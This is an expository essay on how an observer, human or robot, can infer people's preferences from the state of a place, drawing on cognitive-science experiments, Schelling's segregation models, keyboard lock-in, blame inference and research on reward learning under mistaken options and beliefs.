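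The ratings favored the correct answer, but only weakly. A ball that rolls downhill cannot play an ascending scale on either staircase, so participants who trusted what they had learned should have answered +2, but the average was less than 1. The experiment excluded 24 people who failed questions about which steps played the highest and lowest notes, so the results describe people who had just learned the relevant dynamics and were choosing between two named causes. The paper suggests that in less tidy situations, people could weigh each possible cause by how likely it was to begin with and add up the results. This calculation is correct, but it only covers the causes that someone has thought of.

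Lopez-Brau, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting the involvement of agents through physical reasoning*, built a model consisting only of the baseline. They compared it with the judgements of 160 adults, who saw 34 images of one, two or three blocks in a cardboard box. The blocks might have fallen there through a hole in the top, or somebody might have reached in at the side and moved them. The model compared each image with 10,000 drops simulated by a physics engine, the kind of software that makes objects fall and collide in video games. A simulated drop counted as similar if its blocks landed near those in the image. The model allowed some difference in sideways position but almost none in height, so a block on top of another did not count as similar to one lying beside it.

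The model had no information about what a person might want to do with blocks, yet its results correlated at 0.86 with people's judgements of whether somebody had interfered. Participants also considered physics that the arrangement did not show. Some had watched a video of light blocks and others of heavy ones, and a stack directly under the hole seemed more natural to those who thought the blocks were heavy, presumably because heavy blocks bounce less. Lopez-Brau calls these effects subtle and suggests that they might be clearer if each participant saw more than one block weight and box height.

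The model can detect people here without knowing anything about them because a person reaching into the box could leave the blocks more or less anywhere. If every arrangement is about equally probable given a person, the likelihood ratio depends almost entirely on the baseline. In other settings, a low baseline is not enough. The exact scatter of leaves on a lawn is extremely improbable, but it isn't evidence of a gardener, because a gardener would have been no more likely to produce it.

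Too much order can also count against a human maker. Lopez-Brau compares a perfect grid of holes in a sheet of card, which looks machine-made, with a slightly uneven one, which looks as if someone cut it with scissors. Nature would hardly have lined the holes up at all, and a machine would have lined them up better, so the slight errors are evidence for a person over both.

His evidence for this is less direct than the example. In a visual search task with 200 adults, each display showed seven or nine small block towers for three quarters of a second. Participants found a slightly crooked tower among straight ones more accurately and faster (0.83 seconds on average, against 0.90) than a straight one among crooked ones. When he separated the blocks so that they no longer formed towers, the advantage in accuracy shrank by more than half but did not disappear, so some of it must come from simpler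 visual differences. He also did not ask participants whether a person had built the towers, and people can notice something quickly without concluding anything about who made it. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner cite a more relevant finding, that people are more likely to think overly perfect objects were made in a factory than by hand.

### From traces to actions

Knowing that somebody has been in a room doesn't tell us what they did there, and inferring that from a trace seems to be harder than it looks. Lopez-Brau and colleagues mention vervet monkeys, which are socially sophisticated and have different alarm calls for different predators. Yet vervets that see a python's distinctive tracks fail to infer that there is a python in the nearby bush, even if they have seen pythons and their tracks together. A dead gazelle in a tree does not alert them to a leopard either, although a leopard usually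 put it there.

People do much better, at least with cookie crumbs. Crumbs are a useful case because nobody wants them on the floor, yet they are evidence of where the person who dropped them was going, and so of what she wanted. An observer who assumed that every feature of a room was there on purpose would misread them, perhaps by deciding that the person liked crumbs.

Lopez-Brau and colleagues used rooms of 7 by 7 squares in their first experiment. In their model, the crumbs are equally likely to fall on any square of a path, so the probability for each square on a path of n squares is 1/n. If a path of five squares and a path of ten both cross the square with the crumbs, the crumbs are twice as probable given the shorter path.

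People's judgements closely matched this model's, with a correlation of 0.94. The researchers also tested whether participants were following a simple rule about distance, such as picking the nearest corner. They designed the rooms so that the nearest corner was not always the right one, and they fitted a statistical model to participants' answers using the number of doors and the distances from the crumbs to the corners and doors. That model's correlation with people's judgements was only 0.49, even though, unlike the reconstruction model, it had learned from participants' answers.

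In the second experiment, another 40 people saw the same 23 rooms and drew the path they thought the person had taken. On average, the reconstruction model made these drawings about 17,000 times as probable as a rival model did. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the rival was a person who moves at random except that she never steps straight back. Anyone who draws a sensible route to a corner will beat that. A more interesting result came from pooling the drawings. Each participant drew only one path per room, but the proportions of paths that used each door and reached each corner correlated at 0.89 with the ratings from the first experiment. Where one group had been unsure, the other group's drawings disagreed. This is what would happen if each person imagined one plausible past and the more plausible ones came to mind more often. (A third experiment, on whether one or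 two people had left two piles of crumbs, gave a weaker match of 0.76.)

The instructions for the first experiment ruled out wandering, but an observer in a real kitchen has to allow for it. Suppose the three corners are equally likely beforehand, and the crumbs lie on the only direct route to corner A, which covers eight squares, and on no direct route to B or C. If everyone walks directly, the person was certainly heading for A. If half of all visitors wander first, and a wanderer may drop the crumbs on any of the 49 squares, the probability of A falls to 78%. If nine in ten wander, it falls to 46%, not much more than the initial one in three.

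Participants also knew from the start that somebody had been in the room, so the crumb experiments can't show how people first notice a trace. Lopez-Brau and colleagues doubt that people examine every physical scene for signs of others, because that would take too much effort. They think it more likely that something such as order or a humanlike error attracts attention and prompts the reconstruction. If so, people will tend to miss traces without such features.

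At least one study did include aimless behaviour among the answers. In *The Signature of All Things*, Pelz, Schulz and Jara-Ettinger showed 35 children, aged four to six, pictures of pairs of dressers with different drawers left open, and asked which dresser matched what somebody had been doing. In some cases the person was searching for an object and knew exactly where it was, knew roughly, had no idea, or remembered halfway through. In another case she was just playing with the drawers. The children could match the pictures to these states of mind. But they were told which state of mind to look for, whereas an observer who comes across an open dresser has to think of play as a possibility without being prompted.

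### When the evidence is missing

The absence of a trace can be evidence too. A pristine carpet, for example, suggests that nobody has walked on it. If two upside-down cups are on a table, one full of rice and the other covering a few large stones, someone who lifts the first and puts it back will probably spill some grains, but they can lift the second without leaving a trace. A clean table is therefore good evidence that nobody has lifted the cup of rice, but almost no evidence about whether anyone has lifted the other cup. Lopez-Brau and colleagues cite this example from research with children, who can judge which of the two actions is more likely to leave a trace.

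The table may also be clean because somebody tidied up. Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2021), in *What happened here?*, found that when children interpret missing evidence, they consider how hard it would have been to conceal. An example with invented numbers shows why they should. If lifting the rice leaves the table clean only one time in ten, a clean table makes the odds that nobody lifted the rice 10 times higher. If half of those who spill rice sweep up every grain, the table is clean after 55% of liftings (10% plus half of 90%), and the factor drops to about 1.8.

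How long a trace lasts also matters, and the observer again needs the dynamics to work this out. Unbroken snow outside a door is strong evidence that nobody has come out since the snow stopped, but not evidence about the day before. Similarly, the absence of broken pieces around the vase in the corridor is evidence that Alice walks carefully, but weaker evidence if she could have swept them up and bought an identical vase the same afternoon. Even then, the vase is evidence that she likes having one there.

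## Working out whose doing it was

Even when an observer is sure that people caused a state, it may be one that none of them wanted. Suppose two flatmates share a thermostat. One likes 18 degrees, the other likes 24, and they compromise on 21. An observer who assumes that only one person lives there will infer that this person likes 21 degrees. She will keep the flat at 21 even when one flatmate is away for a month and the other could have it as he likes.

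RLSP assumes that a single person, Alice, takes every action, and it has a single set of weights. Lindner and Shah admit that their model ignores how, in any realistic environment, many people act at once and constrain each other. They expect that handling this will probably need new algorithms. The 2019 paper is less explicit, but it suggests modelling several people with different goals in future work. If one resident limits what another can do, RLSP can only treat the result as something Alice wanted or as a slip.

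The same assumption can hide a preference that everybody shares. Suppose four flatmates would each gain 1 unit from a clean sink, but washing up for all of them takes 2 units of trouble, so whoever does it loses by it. With β = 3, the Boltzmann formula gives each flatmate a 5% chance of washing up anyway, so if they decide independently, the sink stays dirty 82% of the time. A single resident who gained all 4 units would leave it dirty about one time in 400. An observer who assumes a single resident will therefore conclude that a clean sink isn't worth the trouble to the people who live there. That holds for each flatmate alone, but the four together would gain twice what the washing-up takes, and all of them would be pleased if a robot did it.

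### Mild preferences and divided neighbourhoods

The best-known example of this problem is racial segregation in American cities. Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, asked what a divided city shows about its residents' wishes, and concluded that "inferences about individual motives can usually not be drawn from aggregate patterns".

His simplest model is a line of people from two groups. Each person counts the four nearest people on either side as neighbours, and is content if at least half of them belong to his own group. The discontented move in turn, from left to right, to the nearest place where half their neighbours will be like them. Anyone who becomes discontented because of these moves gets a turn afterwards. Nobody tries to predict what the others will do.

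Schelling started with 35 people from each group in random order, 26 of them discontented. The first to move was the cross in second place, who had only one other cross among his five neighbours. He passed six people and squeezed in where four of his eight neighbours were crosses. After two rounds everyone was content. The line looked like this before and after:

```
o+ooo++o+oo++oo+++o++o++oo++oo++oo++o+o+oo+++o++ooooo+++ooo+oo++o+o++o
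oooooooo+++++++++++++++oooooooooo+++++++++++++++oooooooooooooooo++++++
```

On average, 81.5% of a person's neighbours now belong to his own group, although nobody demanded more than half. Thirty of the 70 people have no neighbours from the other group. A line of alternating crosses and noughts would also have satisfied everyone except a few people near the ends, so their preferences did not require this pattern. The pattern arose because each move affects other people. Someone who joins his own group makes that place more attractive to others like him and less attractive to everyone else, and he leaves his old neighbours with one fewer of his kind.

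Schelling then put about 140 counters on a board of 208 squares and let each counter's neighbourhood be the eight squares around it. He tried several sets of preferences, with these results:

| What people demand | Own-group neighbours for each neighbour from the other group |
|---|---|
| Both groups want at least half their own; equal numbers | about 5 and about 4 |
| Both groups want about a third; equal numbers | under 1.5 |
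| Both groups want about a third; one group twice as large | 4 for the larger, 2 for the smaller |
| One group wants about a third, the other nearly twice as much; similar numbers | 2 and 2.5 |
| Both groups want three of their own nearby and don't mind the other group | about 3 |

A sharply divided board is good evidence against indifference, because indifferent people would have stayed where chance had put them. But it is poor evidence of what people wanted, because different preferences produced similar patterns. Just under 40% of people ended up with no neighbours from the other group, both when they refused to be outnumbered and when they merely liked having a few of their own kind nearby.

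It is also hard to tell which group is responsible. When one group was nearly twice as demanding as the other, it ended up only slightly more separated, because every cross with a nought for a neighbour gives that nought a cross for a neighbour. The more demanding group did live closer together, with 17% of its territory empty compared with 37% of the other group's. But a minority also crowded together when both groups had the same demands, so crowding has at least two explanations.

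Some preferences do leave a recognizable mark. When Schelling gave people an upper limit on neighbours of their own kind as well as a lower one, the minority tended to spread out in conspicuous lines, and patches of empty squares opened up that neither group would enter. But a mixed neighbourhood isn't always evidence of tolerance. In another of his models, people enter a neighbourhood with a fixed boundary if they can accept its mixture, and leave if they can't. When the majority is twice the size of the minority and people on both sides are fairly tolerant, no mixture lasts, because members of the majority keep arriving until the minority leaves. Making the less tolerant members of the majority even less tolerant can produce a lasting mixture, because they then stay away. An observer who saw only the mixed neighbourhood could wrongly attribute it entirely to the residents' tolerance.

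Schelling ran these models by hand and warned that his samples were too small for serious generalizations. He also left out organized discrimination and differences in income, and accepted that his mechanism might rank only third among the causes of segregation. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online reading guide, praises the model but says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation in America began. An observer of a real city therefore can't use the model to show that the residents' preferences were mild. Their preferences may have been strong, or a landlord or a law may have given them no choice.

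### When early choices decide for everyone

When Schelling moved the same people on his board in a different order, the share with no neighbours from the other group rose from about 40% to two thirds. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur described how the order in which people choose decides the whole outcome in some other situations.

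His model has two products and two kinds of buyer, who arrive in random order. Suppose, in an invented example, that half of all buyers get 3.5 units more value from keyboard A than from keyboard B, and the other half get 3.5 more from B. Each existing user of a keyboard adds 1 unit to its value for the next buyer, perhaps because it is easier to find a teacher or borrow a machine. At first, everyone buys their favourite. But once one keyboard is four users ahead, its lead outweighs anyone's taste, and every later buyer chooses it. One keyboard is certain to get that far ahead eventually, after 16 purchases on average, and each is equally likely to do so. Half of the eventual users would have preferred the other keyboard if it had been as common.

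In this model, a million people using keyboard A is no better evidence that people prefer it than the choices of the few who put it ahead. If 60% of buyers naturally preferred A, it would win 84% of the time, and if 60% preferred B, A would win 16% of the time. Seeing everyone use A therefore favors the first hypothesis by a likelihood ratio of about 5, however many people use it. Treating the million purchases as independent choices is the same mistake as counting two intact vases on the same table as separate evidence, and it would make an observer almost certain that people liked A better.

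Schelling had already listed typewriter keyboards, screw threads and the side of the road on which people drive among things that persist despite inefficiency until someone organizes a change. The economic historian Paul David made the keyboard example famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). In his account, the inventors of an early typewriter arranged the letters partly to stop the type bars from jamming. Typists then learned this layout because offices had it, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. By the time August Dvorak offered an alternative in the 1930s, few people had a reason to change on their own, even though US Navy tests suggested that retraining a typist would pay for itself within ten days.

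Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for the Dvorak layout was poor. They argued that the Navy tests did not make a fair comparison, and pointed out that Dvorak himself had been the Navy's expert on such studies. In a 1956 test for the US government, typists who retrained on Dvorak took weeks to regain their old speed, and then improved less with further practice than those who stayed with QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also observed that early typewriter makers competed hard with different designs, and that a much better layout would have given someone a good reason to pay for retraining.

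Their criticism of the Navy tests is convincing and makes QWERTY a doubtful example of an inferior product winning by accident. But even if they are right about all this, QWERTY's popularity is not good evidence that people like its layout. A person who only wants to use the same keyboard as everyone else will use QWERTY whether the layout is excellent or merely adequate, and so will a person who can't be bothered to relearn, though the reason then is personal inertia. At most, QWERTY's survival suggests that no alternative was so much better that someone could have profited from arranging the switch.

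### Telling the contributors apart

One remedy is to model more than one person. Shah and colleagues suggest dividing a person's reward into a task, such as going to the black door, and a *frame* of background rules, such as not breaking vases. If several people had different tasks but the same frame, an algorithm could in principle separate the two. A robot could then obey the frame while doing its own job, instead of continuing someone else's task. This division seems right in an office where people walk to different desks but all avoid the vase. But an algorithm that took whatever everyone's situation had in common for a shared rule would go wrong in Schelling's line, where nearly everyone lives mostly among their own group. To avoid this, the model would also have to include how each person's moves affect the others.

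Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning includes such effects, but the rewards it infers are even more ambiguous than a single person's. *DIML* (2026) notes that many different reward functions can explain the same *equilibrium*, a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that it can be impossible to recover the exact reward from one fixed pair of players' strategies, or even a reward that leads to the same responses. *MA-UITD* (2026) looks for a representative reward for each person that fits the recorded behaviour, without claiming that it is the true one. These methods learn from behaviour, but someone who finds a dirty sink sees only the result.

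It may help to infer the shared mechanism that turns everyone's actions into payoffs, as *DIML* tries to do, rather than what each person privately wants. In the flat with the dirty sink, this mechanism would be the arrangement by which one person bears all the trouble and four people share the benefit. An observer who knew this would expect a dirty sink even from people who would like a clean one. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) separates a person's own reward from the weight she gives to other people's. This matters when somebody does wash up, since she may be doing it for her own sake or for her flatmates. According to the paper, theory about when such rewards can be identified is still limited.

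An observer can sometimes avoid much of this by finding out who did what. Version-control software such as Git records who changed each line of a file and when, and Wikipedia keeps the earlier versions of its articles. A history like this breaks one joint state into smaller changes, each made by one person who could see what was already there. If the thermostat kept a log, it might show one flatmate setting it to 18 and the other to 24 several times before they settled on 21, revealing both preferences. The log would be even more useful if they never settled, because the final setting would then depend only on who passed the thermostat last.

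The name beside a change is not always that of the person who wanted it. A programmer who runs a tool to tidy the spacing may be recorded as the last author of a thousand lines she never read, and an assistant may type what his manager dictates. People who left a line alone are even harder to interpret, because they may have approved of it, not noticed it, or decided it wasn't worth an argument.

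Comparing places is useful when there is no historical record. Most of the world drives on the right and some countries drive on the left, which would be odd if people had a strong natural preference for one side. In the keyboard example, suppose 20 towns had chosen independently. A should have won in about 17 of them if 60% of buyers preferred it, but in about 10 if tastes were evenly divided. This difference would be harder to see in one large market.

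The towns have to be alike in other ways, though. In Schelling's results, people who wanted about a third of their neighbours to be like them produced a mild division when the groups were equal in size and a much sharper one when one group was twice as large. An observer comparing two such towns might decide that one had more prejudiced residents, when only the group sizes differed. Seeing the same people under different conditions may be more informative. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that a reward learned from behaviour in environments with sufficiently different dynamics can carry over to new environments, even if the observer cannot identify it completely. That result concerns a single decision-maker, so it doesn't remove the difficulties caused by people affecting each other.

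### What blame reveals

People who share a place often know more about who did what than the place shows, and they reveal some of it when they blame someone. Davis, Allen and Gerstenberg, in *Who went fishing?*, tested how much others can learn from such blame. In their experiment, three fishermen share their earnings equally but can't talk to each other before work. Trees sometimes block the road to the village, and then nobody can sell any fish. Each man has time in a day either to fish or to clear trees, and his strength (1, 2 or 3) is the number of sacks of fish he can catch or trees he can clear. All three know each other's strengths and the number of trees.

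The group's result often leaves open who did what. Suppose fishermen A and C have strength 2, B has strength 1, and two trees block the road. If the village sells three sacks, then either A or C must have cleared the road while the other two fished, but nothing in the total can show which. (This case is not from the experiment, which only used days when the group did worse than it could have.)

Fifty participants saw 36 such failures. They learned whether each man had received low, medium or high blame, and had to fill in missing facts about what the men did, how strong they were or how many trees there were. In one pair of cases, a man of strength 3 and two of strength 1 had all gone fishing. When the weak men got most of the blame, participants usually inferred one tree, which either of them could have cleared. When the strong man got most of it, they inferred three trees, which only he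 could have cleared alone.

Davis and colleagues compared these answers with two explanations of blame. In the first, people blame a man for not doing what he should have done, given what he knew. In the second, they blame him according to how close his choice came to making the difference. He gets full blame if the group would have succeeded had he alone acted differently, and half if one other man would also have had to. The first explanation's predictions correlated with participants' answers at 0.84 and the second's at 0.64. Combining them raised the correlation only to 0.85, with nine tenths of the weight on the first. But in an earlier study of the same game, people who assigned blame had considered both. Participants who inferred facts from blame mostly neglected the second, perhaps because it is harder to work out when some facts are missing. They could therefore conclude that a man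 had chosen badly when his choice was reasonable but happened to matter.

The experiment is good evidence that people can infer individual actions and abilities from blame, at least in a small puzzle with known rules. The researchers excluded another 40 people who failed checks on whether they understood how many sacks the men would sell. The experiment doesn't show that people can make the same inferences from a group's result alone, since participants always knew how much blame each man had received. *Inference from social evaluation*, by Davis, Allen and colleagues, extended the work to praise. Participants were told how warmly someone was thanked by a colleague for bringing coffee, and had to infer which route that person had taken to the office.

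In a real kitchen, someone might blame Tom by leaving a note on the fridge saying he never washes up. The note is evidence about Tom, but also about its author, who may have been unfair. The same paper points out that if someone punishes a person who did nothing wrong, an observer might infer that the punisher cares less about justice than about doing harm. Before relying on the note, the observer should consider how likely its author would have been to write it even if Tom had washed up every night.

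## Checking what people were able to do

Tom, who never washes up, may have his arm in plaster. Leaving something as it is only counts as evidence of what a person wants if she could have changed it. Suppose a tenant's bedroom is at 14 degrees in January. She may like sleeping in the cold, or she may have been unable to do anything about it, for one of four reasons:

- Warming the room was impossible. It has no heater.
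- It cost too much. There is a heater, but she can't afford the electricity.
- She didn't know that she could. The switch is behind the wardrobe and nobody told her about it.
- She was wrong about what her actions would do. The numbers on the dial run the opposite way from what she expects, so she turned the heat down while trying to turn it up.

An observer should distinguish these cases, because the cold room is evidence of something different in each. If she has no heater, the cold room is no evidence of whether she wants warmth. If she couldn't afford the electricity, it is evidence that she needed the money more for something else, which limits how much she can want to be warm. If she didn't know about the switch, she never rejected heating, although she may have chosen between the blankets she did know about. If the dial confused her, the room is cold because she set the dial wrong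 while trying to warm it.

The four reasons also belong in different parts of the model. Impossibility and ignorance both remove actions from the opportunity set. Cost belongs in the reward function. A person with a mistaken belief plans with one set of dynamics while the world follows another, but RLSP uses a single set for both.

### Things that nobody could change

Nobody can affect a quasar, the very bright centre of a distant galaxy, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as it is for the vase far from any route through the room. RLSP would leave the weight on such a feature at the centre of its prior, normally zero.

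An inferred reward of zero can mean either that people don't care about something or that there is no evidence of whether they do. Confusing the two is harmless for quasars, which neither people nor robots can affect. It is more worrying for the oxygen in the atmosphere, which people want but didn't make. If a powerful machine were told to stop a bridge from rusting, a reward inferred from the atmosphere would not penalize it for removing the oxygen. Such zeros matter more when people have been able to do less compared with the machine.

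People have raised the amount of carbon dioxide in the air as a by-product of heating and transport, which they did want. An observer could easily misread this too, and infer that they wanted more carbon dioxide.

Submarines and high mountains are better places to learn whether people want oxygen, because the supply there depends on what people do. They spend a lot of money to bring it with them.

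Even infants seem to allow for what a person could not do. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Gergely and colleagues in which infants watched someone light up a toy with their head. The infants were more likely to copy this if the person's hands had been free. A person with free hands presumably has a reason to use their head, but if their hands are full, they may have no better way to light the toy.

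### Weak wishes and high costs

Lindner and Shah give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. They say it would be hard to infer from the room how clean Bob would ideally like it to be. The difficulty is easy to see if tidying is a single choice. If a tidy room is worth v to Bob and tidying costs him c, the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 gives

P(Bob tidies) = 1 / (1 + exp(c − v))

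How often Bob tidies depends only on the difference between c and v. If he hardly cares (v = 1) and finds tidying a moderate nuisance (c = 3), he tidies 12% of the time. He also tidies 12% of the time if he cares a lot (v = 4) but would have to give up badly needed sleep to do it (c = 6). An observer could visit on a hundred working days and still not be able to tell which is the case.

Now suppose Bob has a day off, when tidying has a disutility of 2 whichever Bob he is. The first Bob, whose wish is weak, tidies with probability 27%, and the second, whose wish is strong, with probability 88%. A tidy room that evening is 3.3 times as likely if the wish is strong, and a messy one is about 6 times as likely if it is weak.

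The observer has to know how much Bob gives up by tidying on his day off, not just that it is less than before. If she knows only that it has fallen by 2, both Bobs should now tidy half the time, and she is no better off. A day off is useful because she has some idea of what an hour is worth to a person with nothing urgent to do.

She may not need to wait for one, because a single room can contain evidence of several activities that take different amounts of time or effort. She can learn more by comparing them than from the mess alone. If Bob has a half-finished 2,000-piece jigsaw on his table, he has had some free hours and did not spend them tidying. If his desk is spotless and only the floor is messy, he may care about order where he works, or may only have had time for the desk.

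RLSP is poorly suited to such comparisons. Its reward function scores states, not actions, so RLSP accounts for effort only through what else the person could have done in the same number of steps. If Bob's job is not among the features, the algorithm cannot represent what he would have given up by tidying, and it will attribute the mess to his taste or his mistakes.

### How people allow for cost

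Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose that people take cost into account when they interpret each other's actions. In what they call the *naive utility calculus*, an observer assumes that a person estimates the reward of each plan, subtracts its cost, and carries out the plan with the highest result, if it is above zero. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to infer the rewards and costs that would best explain what the person did. Because the proposal is about how people think others decide, it could be right even though people often decide differently.

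In one experiment, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were nearer. The children recognised that the puppet preferred crackers even though it had chosen each snack once, so they were not simply counting its choices. When the snacks were equally far away, reaching either one took the same effort, so only preference could explain the choice.

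Another experiment tested the reverse inference, from preferences to abilities. The children learned that one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and that another liked both equally. The researchers then put the cookies on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took the cookies. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb. The puppet that liked both equally had no reason to climb, so its choice was no evidence of whether it could.

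Two-year-olds judge people who don't help in a similar way. They saw one puppet start a musical toy at the first attempt and another only after several. When both refused to start it for a parent, the toddlers judged the less competent puppet to be nicer, presumably because helping would have taken it more effort. Tom's flatmates might judge him the same way if they knew about his arm.

In all three experiments the children could see how much effort each choice took, as a distance, a height or a number of attempts, and they watched the choices being made. The observer of Bob's room can see neither his working hours nor his choices. The experiments show that children can do the subtraction once they have the numbers, but the observer of a real room has to find the numbers first, and that is most of the work.

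An observer may also be unable to tell which part of an activity a person wants and which part she only tolerates. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out that people sometimes enjoy an action and accept a bad result, and they suggest that observers assume people put up with the action to get the outcome unless this fails to explain the behaviour. A neat vegetable garden could belong to someone who puts up with weeding because she wants vegetables, or to someone who likes weeding and gives most of the vegetables away. A robot that did the weeding would please the first person and annoy the second.

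### What people knew about

Ignorance is harder to observe than distance, but the layout of a place often limits what a person could have known. *POPKI* (Chen, Chung and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that uses the layout to infer what someone prefers and what they know together. It works on animated scenes in which a coloured block with eyes moves towards one of two objects. The model uses the geometry of the scene to calculate which objects the block could see at each moment, and keeps track of which ones the block knows about. It then infers how much the block likes each object from the routes the block takes, given what the block knows.

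They tested the model against the judgements of 84 adults. Participants watched the block approach the same object several times, in one of three situations. The block could see both objects throughout, it could see both until a barrier came down and hid one, or a barrier hid one from the start. Then both objects were visible, and the block went either to its usual object or to the other one. Participants rated how surprising its choice was.

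Participants found a switch much more surprising than a repeat if the block had always seen both objects. The gap averaged 1.92 in standardised units, compared with 1.54 if a barrier had come down partway through and about 1.0 if the block had only ever seen one object. Participants evidently gave less weight to a choice the block had made without knowing the alternative. They still gave it some weight, perhaps because they were not certain what the block knew. The model starts with an even chance that the block knows about an object it hasn't seen.

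The model's results correlated with participants' judgements at 0.85. It did not reproduce the drop from 1.92 to 1.54. That drop may reflect participants' suspicion that the block had forgotten the hidden object, but the paper calls it both insignificant and considerable, so it is unclear how much there is to explain. A neural network that learned to predict the block's movements without separately representing what the block knew reached only 0.38. Two general vision-language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did even worse, but both are old now, so their scores are poor evidence of what current systems can do.

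The participants were shown the block's movements and the barriers, and the model was given the same information. An observer in a kitchen has to reconstruct what people could see, and sometimes can. If an unopened jar of good coffee is behind a row of tins on the top shelf, it is poor evidence that a short resident prefers the instant coffee beside the kettle. It would be better evidence if it were beside the kettle too.

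### Options that only the observer can see

An observer who is wrong about which options a person was choosing from can also be wrong about what the person wants. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. They note that a state of the world can also be treated as a choice, made from all the states that the person could have reached in the time available.

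The researchers tested what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. They used four simulated rooms of 20 by 20 squares, each with a goal in one corner and patches of lava. A simulated person picked the best route from her own set of options, and a robot inferred her reward while assuming a different set. The researchers then measured *regret*, which is how much less true reward the robot earned than it would have earned by assuming the right set. Negative regret means the mistake helped. Each row of the table averages 24 cases.

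| Was the best option open to her? | The robot's assumed set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | left out some of her options | 0.04 |
| Yes | included options she didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | did both | −0.001 |
| No | included options she didn't have | 0.228 |
| No | did both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors made no difference to what the robot did. The first two rows mirror each other exactly. Freedman and colleagues prove that this must happen when the person would pick the same option from either of two sets, because mistaking one set for the other then does exactly as much harm as the opposite mistake does good. The harm averages out to zero if both mistakes are equally likely. An observer who habitually overestimates what people can do makes one mistake much more often than the other, so they can't count on the harm averaging out.

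The last row is much worse, although a single case accounts for about half of its average. Here the option the person chose can be the worst one in the robot's set. In one example, both routes open to the person were long and went through a lot of lava, and she took the slightly better one. The robot compared her route only with shorter ones that had less lava, none of which were open to her, so it inferred that she wanted a long walk and plenty of lava when she wanted a short walk and little lava.

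The same thing can happen with bathroom tiles. Suppose a landlord lets a tenant choose between brown and orange, and she picks brown. If she likes pale tiles, she scores white and grey at 2, brown at 0 and orange at −2. If she likes brown, she scores brown at 2 and the rest at 0. With β = 1, the probability of picking brown is 0.88 in either case, so her choice is no evidence of which tiles she likes. But an observer who thinks she chose between brown, white and grey calculates a probability of 0.06 if she likes pale tiles and 0.79 if she likes brown. Starting from even odds, the observer becomes 93% sure that the tenant likes brown.

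Freedman and colleagues suggest erring on the side of a large assumed set, since this makes the mistake in the last row less likely. That is sensible if the observer might otherwise leave out options that people had, but it helps little in the tenant's case. Adding orange to the observer's list only reduces the likelihood ratio from about 12 to 11, because the error comes from including the white and grey tiles, which the tenant could not have chosen. The advice also rests on option sets drawn at random, which Freedman and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. In a fifth room, where the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, the robot did badly because it assumed that she had rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal.

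Sometimes a person does something that the observer thought impossible, which shows that the observer's list of what the person could do is wrong. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot fall back on some safe behaviour when this happens. For example, an observer who believes that the building has only brown and white tiles should realise that her list is wrong when she finds orange ones in the flat next door.

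### When people are wrong about what their actions do

The tenant with the confusing dial had the right options and chose sensibly between them, given what she believed. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, try to recover such beliefs from behaviour. They keep the Boltzmann formula but calculate each action's value using the dynamics the person believes in, which they call her *internal dynamics*. An action that looks foolish in the real world may be close to the best one under her internal dynamics.

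This adds an unknown, since a strange action could now come from a strange wish or a strange belief. The solution is to watch people first on tasks whose goals are known. The algorithm looks for internal dynamics that make their actions on those tasks probable, then uses them to infer what the person wants on a new task. One known task isn't enough, because the belief that every action leads straight to the goal would explain anything the person did. With several tasks, the same beliefs have to explain actions aimed at different goals.

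They tested this on a simulated person in a grid of 49 squares whose controls were scrambled, so that pressing "left" might move her down. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed she knew what the buttons did, failed to recover her reward. It succeeded when given the internal dynamics the algorithm had learned. A rival method that estimated her reward and her beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than inverse reinforcement learning with the learned dynamics.

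Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player tries to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed a lot, and played as if gravity were weaker than it was. The algorithm found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. When the computer translated each action into one that would have the effect the player seemed to expect, people landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

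This is good evidence that the learned dynamics were useful, but weaker evidence that the players believed them, because someone who knows how fast the game is but can't react in time would play in much the same way. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may understand the real dynamics and still plan with a simpler version. The game also didn't test whether the method can discover what real people want, since everyone knew the aim was to land between the flags.

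An observer of a single state has no known tasks to practise on, but she may find other signs of what the person was after. A hot-water bottle and three blankets on the bed suggest that the tenant wants to be warm. If the dial is also turned all the way to one end, a mistake about the dial becomes a better explanation than a taste for the cold. (Errors that persist when people know perfectly well what will happen, such as putting off a chore that they want done, need a different model.)

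### Working out what people considered

Economists have the same difficulty with shoppers as the robot had with the peanuts. Sales data show what people bought but rarely which products they looked at, which economists call the *consideration set*. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) notes that a person's choice reveals what she likes best if she considered everything on offer. At the other extreme, where she considered only one thing, it reveals nothing about her preferences.

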